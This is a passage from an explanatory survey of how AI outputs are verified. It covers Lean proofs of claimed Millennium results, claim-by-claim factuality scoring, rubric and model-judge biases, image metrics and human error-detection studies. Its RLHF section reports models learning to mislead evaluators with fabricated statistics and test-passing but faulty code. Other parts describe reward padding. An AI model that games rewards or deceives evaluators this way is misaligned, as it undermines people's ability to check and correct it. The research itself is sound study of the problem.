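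Woit's objection could hold even if every line of the Lean proof is valid. He questions whether the theorem is the one the prize asks for, which no proof-checking kernel can verify. Jaffe and Witten wrote the problem's official description. Jaffe was on the committee that accepted the result, and Mint reported that Witten called it a "very important milestone". Both facts count in OpenAI's favour, but neither resolves the objection about the description's wording.

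OpenAI's announcement also referred to a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of the known particles and forces other than gravity. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. He calls the committee's assessments of this further material highly incomplete. If he is right, the phrase overstates what the theorem proves, much as the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` would if given to a trivial statement.

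A formal proof may also fail to match the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written argument, Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The problem is therefore solved, but the formal check does not show that the argument in the paper, which mathematicians have been trying to follow, is correct.

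### Results that people have to read

When an AI system provides only a written argument, experts have to check it by reading, as they did with OpenAI's quasi-Riemann work. One manuscript placed all the relevant zeros at real parts no greater than 7/8, and another gave the weaker bound of 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, reports that in October the mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques had contributed to the work, said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, while he and others continued to review it. Alpöge's proof then settled the conclusion, because zeros with a real part of 1/2 satisfy both bounds. It did not establish that the manuscripts' own arguments were sound, and they could still contain a gap.

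A new factoring method from Google shows why some claims need a proof even when individual outputs are easy to check. Anyone can check a single answer by multiplying the factors, but Google claims in its paper that the method is fast for every number, which no collection of examples could prove. No outside expert had checked the argument when the columnist Леви wrote about it in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*.

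Even results with formal versions still wait to be checked. By 30 November the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 announced proofs, according to a count that Леви cites. The kernel checks a proof quickly, as the Riemann proof showed, but somebody still has to examine what each theorem states.

### Proofs about software

Developers can use the same tools to prove that a program meets its specification for every input. Before Lean, de Moura helped create Z3, a program that answers logical questions automatically, and Microsoft used it to find thousands of defects in its software. But the proofs were too brittle for whole programs, because a small edit to the code could break them, according to Lean FRO (2026).

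Microsoft now uses Lean to verify parts of SymCrypt, its main encryption library. Engineers write the code in the programming language Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean. Other people then prove in Lean that the code meets its specification. In *Lean*, a set of slides on the project, de Moura emphasises that the proofs cover code as engineers ordinarily write it, not a simplified version. When the engineers optimise the code for new hardware, someone has to adapt the proofs, a burden that de Moura calls real and unavoidable but manageable. De Moura created Lean and has an interest in its success, though Lean FRO notes that Microsoft Research has also published an account of the work.

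Encryption suits this method well because published standards already define exactly which output a cipher must produce for each input. A proof that the code follows the standard still assumes that Aeneas translated the Rust code faithfully and that the compiler and processor work correctly. Code that produces the correct output can still be insecure, because an attacker may be able to work out a key from how long the program takes to run. A specification that covers only the output does not rule this out.

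For many programs, developers prove a more modest property. de Moura also describes a project to prove that Google's image decoder jxl-rs never panics, Rust's term for stopping abruptly because of an error. This guarantee is valuable in software that opens files from untrusted sources. But a decoder that turned every file into a blank picture would also satisfy this specification.

AI can now write many of the proofs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a project to translate the 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from the proof language Rocq into Lean, and to prove each translation faithful. AI models completed 97% on their own, and finished the rest after people had spent about two days solving six very hard ones. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed nearly three years for the whole job. Its software also generated the specifications, so nobody had to decide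 case by case what counted as correct. This was possible because the original text already fixed what each translation had to mean, whereas a developer who wants a new program has no such original to compare it with.

In early 2026, Lean also still lacked many of the necessary definitions. *CSLib* (2026), which introduces a library intended to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics, describes the existing computer science in Lean as quite limited. If a concept is missing, somebody has to define it formally before anyone can state a theorem about it, and each new definition may differ from what people mean. Requests for ordinary software are even further from a formal specification. For example, the user who wanted pyreverse to read type labels described the problem in a couple of sentences and gave one example of the desired output.

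## Automatic scoring of generated text and images

A person who asks a language model for a biography or a medical explanation provides no tests or formal specification for checking the answer. Developers still have to score thousands of these answers, so they use substitutes such as a reference answer, a collection of web pages, a checklist or another model's rating.

### Matching a recorded answer

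The simplest method is to ask only questions with short answers. A program extracts the model's final answer, converts equivalent forms such as "0.5" and "1/2" to the same format, and compares the result with the recorded correct answer. If the wording can vary, a model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) graded answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. When they regraded the same answers with a second judge, up to a third of the labels changed.

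Scores also depend on how "I don't know" is counted. On 1,000 short factual questions, a small model declined 81.2% and got 3.4% right, or 18.1% of those it attempted. After training meant to make it more factual, it declined 85.1% and got 3.2% right, or 21.5% of attempts. Wrong answers fell from 15.4% to 11.7% of all questions, but the higher accuracy on attempted questions does not mean that the model had learned more facts.

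### Wrong answers in the answer key

As models improve, benchmark makers write harder questions, and the answers become harder to check too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions at the edge of expert knowledge. FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, used human reviewers and AI to audit the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

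Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs changed only the explanation of an answer, which does not affect scores, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers found. One wrong answer concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts words and a second accepts or rejects them. The question asked what share of the words the second model should accept if both models are the same. The answer key had "less than 1" because hardware introduces small numerical differences, but in theory the share is exactly 1.

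Correcting the questions and answers raised the models' scores considerably. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on all the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those whose wording or answer had changed. Dividing the first gain by the second suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect the score. The true size of the correction is less certain because frontier models helped to check the questions and propose repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the new key may still be biased towards answers that such models tend to give.

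The physicists Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reached a lower figure for physics in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They examined 99 of the physics questions and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They also showed that a wrong reference answer can mislead a model that is checking the reasoning. Seven models checked faulty solutions alongside an answer labelled as known to be correct. When that answer was the solution's own wrong conclusion, the models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the solutions than when it was the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they were given no answer.

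One easy way to find errors in an answer key is to check the questions where nearly every model's answer differs from the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that this method found two wrong answers in the key of a 28-question high school statistics exam. The method misses errors in the key that the models also make.

### Checking a text claim by claim

A biography has no single right wording, but most of its statements are true or false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore proposed splitting a text into short claims that each contain one piece of information, and looking each claim up in a chosen source. For a text y, the score is

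f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y).

Min and colleagues split each answer into short factual claims and calculated the share that a source supports. A model's score is the average share over the questions it answers. They scored claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. People first split biographies into claims and checked them against Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, ranging from 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Min and colleagues then automated the process with a language model and a search of Wikipedia, and the automatic scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones.

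Suppose that a model writes this about Brown and colleagues' trial:

*A 2020 trial compared immediate treatment of a collapsed lung with watchful waiting in 361 patients. Within eight weeks, the lung had re-expanded in 98.5% of the treated patients but only 94.4% of the others.*

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A 2020 trial compared immediate treatment with watchful waiting | Supported |
| The trial had 361 patients | Supported by a web page with the same typing error |
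| The lung re-expanded in 98.5% of treated patients | Supported |
| The lung re-expanded in 94.4% of the others | Supported |

The text scores 100% even though it gives the wrong number of patients; the trial had 316. If the search had found no page that mentions the number, even the correct figure would have failed. More seriously, the text leaves out the relapses, which were nearly twice as common among the treated patients. A reader will conclude that immediate treatment is better, but this conclusion is not on the list of claims. Adding the relapse rates would make the text much more useful without raising its score.

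Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures only the precision of a text's content, so a model can raise it by writing less. It also measures whether a source supports that content, which is not quite the same as truth. They examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. The annotators had mislabelled three, and an error in Wikipedia accounted for one.

A text can also mislead by presenting true events in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she goes out with John. Moving the outing to the start makes it look like the cause of the violence. Zheng and colleagues built 1,303 sets of such texts from summaries of books and television episodes. FActScore's AUROC for telling the faithful summaries from the rearranged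 ones was 50.5%, barely above chance. The best evaluator they tried, a model that read each text whole, reached 64.2%. All of the models tested were small or are now dated, so current ones may do better at reading the whole text. Using a better model to check isolated claims would not help much, because splitting a text into claims removes their order.

Splitting can cause other errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that splitting may add information that is not in the text or drop claims that are wrong. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that if a splitting program replaces a wrong birth date with the right one, the score goes up even though the text is still wrong. Recent programs seem to make few such errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that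 misstated the original text and another 13 that made sense only in context.

Most newer methods try to keep that context. *DnDScore* (2024) checks each claim together with its context, which changes some of the verdicts, and *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the facts they qualify. How finely to split claims is less clear. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting improved fact-checking accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on complex scientific statements but by only 0.2 points on already simple ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed. It also describes a highly successful system, VeriFin, which uses logic software to test financial claims against companies' filed figures and accepted none of 600 incorrect claims. A company's filed revenue is a single number in a known place, which is rarely true of the facts in a biography.

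Amatya and colleagues measured how much the scores depend on the scoring method. They used VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that skips unverifiable statements and checks the rest against web search results. Excluding claims irrelevant to the question lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered it by about 20 points and changed which models scored higher. These shifts were larger than the differences between the five training methods they were comparing.

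Two people also labeled 300 claims. Where they agreed, about 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted were supported, but so were about 35% of those it rejected. These wrong rejections can make a score much too low. The untrained model's biographies, for example, had a measured precision of 35%, but if the same rates apply to them, about 57% of their claims were supported (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35).

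Developers also use claim-by-claim scores as rewards in training, which rewards padding. One of the five methods used a reward based mainly on S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. A text with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 9/11, or 0.82. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 19/21, or 0.90. Such filler appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, a share no higher than for the other methods that produced long texts, so the reward had little visible effect on padding after a short training run.

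### Grading with a rubric

A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer should contain. For a question about a collapsed lung, it might require the answer to describe both treatments, mention the risk of a relapse and explain when to go back to hospital. A person or a model judge decides which items the answer satisfies and adds up the points. Unlike claim-by-claim checking, this method can penalise omissions, but only those the rubric's author thought of. An answer that wrongly puts the risk of relapse at 60% still earns the point for mentioning it, unless the rubric gives the correct figure.

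A fixed rubric becomes less reliable when a model trains against it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write fiction, with a judge's rubric score as the reward. The score rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model's stories did not consistently improve. Results were better when the judge compared pairs of stories and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 training steps. Human readers then preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence of better fiction, but a story does not have to be true, so we can infer little from it about whether the same training would make factual answers more accurate.

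Rubrics can also measure how hard a text looks to check. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, applied one to false and misleading news articles written by seven language models. A judge gives each article 1 to 5 points on five scales:

- how many specific, falsifiable claims it contains
- how much harm it could do if people believed it
- how authoritative its sources appear
- how closely it resembles real journalism
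- how much work it would take to check, from under a minute to claims that need an expert or may be impossible to verify

The scores reflect a first impression, like that of an editor deciding what to check. Two people scored 100 articles without looking anything up, and the researchers adjusted the main judge's instructions until its scores agreed reasonably well with the human scores. Only the last scale directly rates the effort of checking. An article full of falsifiable claims scores high on the first scale even if a single search would refute it, so the overall average mixes how urgent a check seems with how hard it would be.

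Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent with web search check the articles. Those that had looked laborious to verify contained more claims that the agent found too little evidence to support or refute. But the apparent authority of an article's sources was largely unrelated to how many of its claims were supported.

Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average, and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive writing model to 169 for the cheapest. Search fees made up about two thirds of the cost of checking, so the ratio could change quickly with prices. It also leaves out the cost of the experts who would be needed to check some claims.

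### Model judges

A model judge receives a question and one or two answers, and returns a score or picks the better answer. It is biased if a change that does not affect the content changes the result. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) puts this as an equation. If T is an edit that keeps an answer's facts and logic the same, such as a change of tone, an unbiased judge's score s satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

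meaning that the edit makes no difference on average. Testers can also show the judge two answers of equal merit, one of them longer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) subtracts the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. A judge with no length bias scores zero.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, made the test harder by giving the advantage in style to the wrong answer. In one version, for example, the wrong answer cited invented studies and the right answer cited nothing. In another, the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant. There were 500 pairs for each feature, and the judges picked the right answer this often:

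| What favoured the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Invented citations had by far the largest effect, with Gemma doing about as well as chance. Some of its errors may be due to ignorance rather than bias, and the table has no row for unaltered answers that would separate the two. But Gemma got 93% of the pairs with confident wording right, and those came from the same collection of questions, so ignorance can't explain most of the difference. The tests of length and formatting used school mathematics problems, which a judge can solve for itself, so the high scores on them may not carry over to questions it can't solve.

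Warning the judge about invented citations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% with Claude as the judge and from 51.0% to 74.8% with Gemma. Asking the judge to review its verdict helped less. It often identified the citation as invented and the claim as false but still labelled its original verdict unbiased.

More capable judges are less biased on the whole. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of a very small model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of larger models' verdicts. Judges with access to evidence can still be biased. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with tools inspected a database and confirmed that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows correctly, but still failed the agent after seeing a false assessment attributed to an expert.

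Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If their verdicts instead have a correlation of 0.5, the statistical model in *When the Judge Changes* implies that the majority is right only 81.6% of the time, hardly better than one judge.

### Preference votes

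Companies also ask people which of two answers they prefer. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The votes are turned into ratings like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the fiction experiment, where a model cast the votes, the trained model was rated 1181 and the original model 1000. From these ratings, the formula predicts that the trained model would receive 73.9% of the votes, which is the share it received. A rating summarises how often voters choose a model's answers, but not why they choose them.

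Voters who don't know the correct answer have to judge by something else, such as polish. Suppose three voters in ten know the answer, and the others choose the more polished response 80% of the time. A polished wrong answer will then beat a plain right one with 56% of the votes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human judges and models. Collecting more votes makes a rating more precise but does not remove a bias that the voters share.

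### Recognising facts that a model cannot produce

Model judges would be of little use if they could recognise only answers they could have written themselves. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call the difference between the ability to produce answers and the ability to recognise them the generation–verification gap, and distinguish three forms of it. A factual gap is like the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. A computational gap exists where a solution is easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. An aesthetic gap exists where someone can recognise good writing without being able to produce it.

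The fiction experiment gives some evidence of an aesthetic gap. Motwani and colleagues had a model write several stories and pick the best, and its picks were judged better than its average story. But another model made that judgment, and no fact could show the judgment to be wrong.

Factual gaps are easier to measure because the answers are known. Davidson and colleagues invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight small and medium-sized models on sentences that stated them. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to other subjects, they lost the ability to produce the fact much faster than the ability to confirm it. When the researchers changed a fact, such as the disease's cure, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well.

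Larger models behaved similarly with real facts. Suppose that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 basketball game, and Alice is right. GPT-5.4 gave the right score for 50% of games from this period. When it was asked about a particular score instead, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If the two verdicts are independent, asking about both scores has four possible outcomes:

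- only Alice's score is accepted: 70.4%
- only Bob's score is accepted: 2.4%
- both are accepted: 9.6%
- neither is accepted: 17.6%

The model therefore settles about 73% of such disputes, and it favours the right person in about 97% of those. This is much better than a coin toss, but somebody has to propose the right score first. The result also depends on how plausible the wrong score is, since a model rejects an absurd score more easily. Asking the model to reason for longer did not close the gap.

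The experiment with updated facts matters for checking because facts change constantly, and new reports seldom say which older ones they replace. Large models showed a weaker form of the same confusion about the American music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held a given position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. A judge that relies on memory may therefore accept an answer that used to be correct. Consulting a second model only partly solves this, because models from OpenAI and Google failed on the same stock-market questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

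### Images that look real

A generated image can look realistic and still be wrong in two ways. It can fail to match the prompt, for example by showing a red cube to the right of a blue ball when the prompt asked for it on the left. It can also misrepresent something real, such as the anatomy of a heart, the figures in a bar chart or the spelling of a street sign.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), long the standard score for image generators, measures realism. A tester collects thousands of real images and thousands of generated ones. An image classifier called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers, or features, that describe its visual content. The tester then computes the average of the features in each set (μ_r for the real images, μ_g for the generated ones) and their covariance matrices (Σ_r and Σ_g), which record how the features vary together. The score is

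FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and 6 and 4 in the generated ones, the FID is 1² + 2² = 5.

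This formula does not use the prompts. Suppose someone takes 10,000 real photographs with accurate captions and shuffles the captions, so that a request for a bicycle now returns a photograph of a cat. The set of images is the same, so its FID against the original photographs is zero, even though almost every image is wrong for its caption. A set of accurate pencil drawings, however, would have a high FID against photographs. The score also cannot assess a single image, because it compares the statistics of whole sets.

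Tests of prompt faithfulness check each image separately. A language model turns the prompt into questions, such as "Is there a cube?", "Is the cube red?" and "Is the cube to the left of the ball?" A second model that can process images answers them, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt. The shuffled photographs would fail most of their questions, and the pencil drawings could pass all of theirs. A failed question also shows what is wrong with the image, which an FID does not.

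These tests depend on the accuracy of the model that answers the questions. If the model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect image has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten questions in a ten-question test. Questions drawn from a prompt also tend to have "yes" as the expected answer, so a model that says yes too readily will pass faulty images. Davidson and colleagues found this bias in some language models used to check facts. A tester can measure it by adding questions to which the answer should be "no".

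The questions also come from the prompt, so they cover only what the prompt mentions. If a student requests a labelled diagram of the human heart, the questions will be whether the image shows a heart and whether it has labels. A diagram that attaches the aorta to the wrong chamber can pass on both, and it may look just like a textbook diagram. To catch the mistake, a checker needs a description of a real heart. For some images, such a reference is easy to get. A program can compare the text on a generated sign with the requested words letter by letter, or the heights of a chart's bars with the data behind them.

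## Experiments on whether people can spot wrong outputs

Developers can use automatic scores to compare models, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has only their own judgment to tell whether the answer is right. Researchers test that judgment by showing people outputs that the researchers already know are right or wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones people accept.

### Fluency as a sign of competence

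Readers have long treated a good explanation as a sign that its author knows the subject. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says this worked in mathematics because terrible mathematicians also wrote terribly about it and emphasised the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," Tao says, because AI-written proofs look convincing whether or not they are right.

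If every answer is well written, readers can't use the quality of the writing to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose, for example, that 70% of the answers on a website are right, and that 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones are well written. A well-written answer is then right 87.5% of the time. If a language model now writes every answer well but still gets only 70% right, that figure falls to 70%, and readers who trust good writing as much as before will be too confident.

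*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. On the exam questions, people were generally too confident in the models. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they rated the right one as more probable only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers ranked the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that people did not get from the explanations.

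In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and some participants saw only the answer with a phrase such as "I am sure". People became more confident as the explanations got longer, but no better at spotting errors. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase, a difference small enough to be chance.

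Participants took notice when a model wrote "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that conveys its uncertainty more accurately by keeping only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. In this subset, people's confidence tracked correctness better, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. When participants overruled the models, they were right 33% of the time, while the models were right on 39% of those questions.

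The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Current models are right more often on everyday questions, which makes high confidence in their answers more reasonable. That does not mean people have become better at finding the remaining errors.

People may also rely more on an answer's form as the material gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rated answers from several language models over three rounds. They often confused correctness with relevance or consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted some well-written wrong answers. The study was exploratory, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

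### Training on human approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people give polished outputs higher ratings, the training may make outputs more polished without making them more correct.

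Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect early on, using two small models, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could read a typical one in full. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests.

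The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training. For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training |
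|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they had not become careless. Most of them made more errors on the trained models' outputs, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

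Wen and colleagues also found that, before training, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer and cited its fabricated statistics as the reason.

In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After this training, the model's faulty programs often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but the evaluators recognized only the earlier model's program as wrong. The trained model's programs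 were also harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their tests.

The main objection to the study is that the training gave the model little chance to become more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Using GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, they estimated that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened versions. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

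Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward, but gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. When they reran the original set-up, accuracy fell as the reward rose. With the newer model and shortened stories, it hardly improved but did not fall. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model as well as on the missing text. In the programming task, the code had shortened about a third of the problems, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

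Wen's team replies that limited information was part of the design, because real raters do not have time to check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentioned this. They agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they object to treating this experiment as evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

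Whatever the merits of this objection, evaluators who had the passages accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. A control experiment is consistent with the critique, since models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The two studies suggest that evaluators are most at risk of being misled when training rewards persuasive answers whether or not they are right. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with people, so nobody knows how evaluators would have judged the errors their more accurate model still made.

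### Measuring whether a justification helps

In *Justified or Just Convincing*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in released models that had not been trained for the purpose. They examined the models at successive stages of training and asked whether a model's justification for an answer helps a reader judge that answer, a property they call error verifiability.

Simply counting correct verdicts does not measure this, because a reader who accepts everything does well whenever the model is usually right. A reader may also do well because the answers are easy to check without any justification. Zhu and colleagues therefore collect a verdict on the answer alone and a verdict on the answer with its justification. They sort the cases into four groups and calculate the share of correct verdicts with the justification in each:

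- v₁: wrong answers that the reader accepted without a justification
- v₂: wrong answers that the reader rejected without one
- v₃: right answers that the reader rejected without one
- v₄: right answers that the reader accepted without one

The balanced score is the average,

v_bal = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4.

A reader who accepts everything gets 0 for both groups of wrong answers and 1 for both groups of right answers, so the overall score is 0.5, the same as random guessing. A score of 1 would mean readers with the justification always reached the right verdict.

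Collecting enough human verdicts would have been expensive, so Zhu and colleagues used three language models as readers and compared them with 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English. Each student judged eight answers to competition-style mathematics problems without a justification and eight with one. The students were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. If every student judged all 16 answers, those rates correspond to 127 and 123 correct verdicts out of 152, so the study is far too small to show that justifications make people less accurate. But it suggests that the justifications added little for students who could work on the problems themselves.

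Justifications helped the model readers much more when the models could not reason first, raising their accuracy from 55.0% with the answer alone to 84.8%. For the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues let the models reason about the bare answers, which brought their results closer to the students'. Agreement between models and students was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main results therefore describe model readers, which have their own biases, and are only indirect evidence about people.

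Training greatly improved the accuracy of the two model families that Zhu and colleagues followed, but did not consistently improve the balanced score. On school mathematics, the score rose while the models learned from example answers and fell after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better-liked of two answers. It fell mainly because the readers became worse at judging wrong answers. They caught 71.7% of Tulu 3.1's errors in the first group before preference training and 60.2% afterwards. Across seven models from different developers, the most accurate tended to have the lowest scores.

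Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong justifications more fluent, which removes clues that they are wrong. Wen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but they could also have arisen because the more accurate models stopped making the glaring errors that are easiest to catch. Comparing average scores for different sets of errors cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

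### Obvious and elusive errors in descriptions of images

A reader can check a description of a photograph against the photograph, so one might expect errors in it to be easy to find. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable*, tested this and built a collection of image questions called ITHV. They had 65 volunteers judge whether statements matched images, with five people per item and a limit of 20 seconds. For statements that contained an error, the results defined two categories:

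- An error is obvious if at least four of the five people judged the statement correctly.
- An error is elusive if at most two did, or if three did and the median response took more than 12 seconds.

The collection has 1,114 items with obvious errors, 715 with elusive errors and 899 with none. The remaining errors, which three people caught fairly quickly, are classed as neither obvious nor elusive. In a photograph of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% of people rejected the statement that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the statement that the boat was wooden. People can see the clouds, but have to infer what the boat is made of. A careful reader would therefore not always catch an elusive error, because in some cases a casual viewer may be unable to tell from the image whether a statement is true.

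Pang and colleagues then trained three models that can process images. Ordinary training rewarded a model only for correct answers. Their alternative also took account of how hard each error was to spot. If a is the share of people who judged an item correctly, the reward for an answer was

- 1 if the answer was right
- −k(1 − a) if it was wrong,

where the training program adjusted k to keep the overall risk near a chosen limit. A mistake on an item that only 20% of people judged correctly thus cost four times as much as one on an item that 80% judged correctly.

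The researchers took descriptions from one of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, before training and after each kind of training. They picked 100 wrong sentences from each version's descriptions. Ten participants then judged whether the sentences matched the images, without knowing which version had written them.

| | Test questions the model got right | Wrong sentences that people detected | Average time per sentence |
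|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 s |
| After ordinary training | 77.3% | 60.0% | 13.2 s |
| After verifiability-aware training | 79.0% | 77.2% | 11.8 s |

Ordinary training made the model more accurate but its remaining errors harder for people to detect. The training rewarded correctness, not human approval, so errors can become harder to detect even when a model is not trained to please raters. The alternative training improved both accuracy and people's ability to detect errors, which suggests that developers do not have to sacrifice one for the other.

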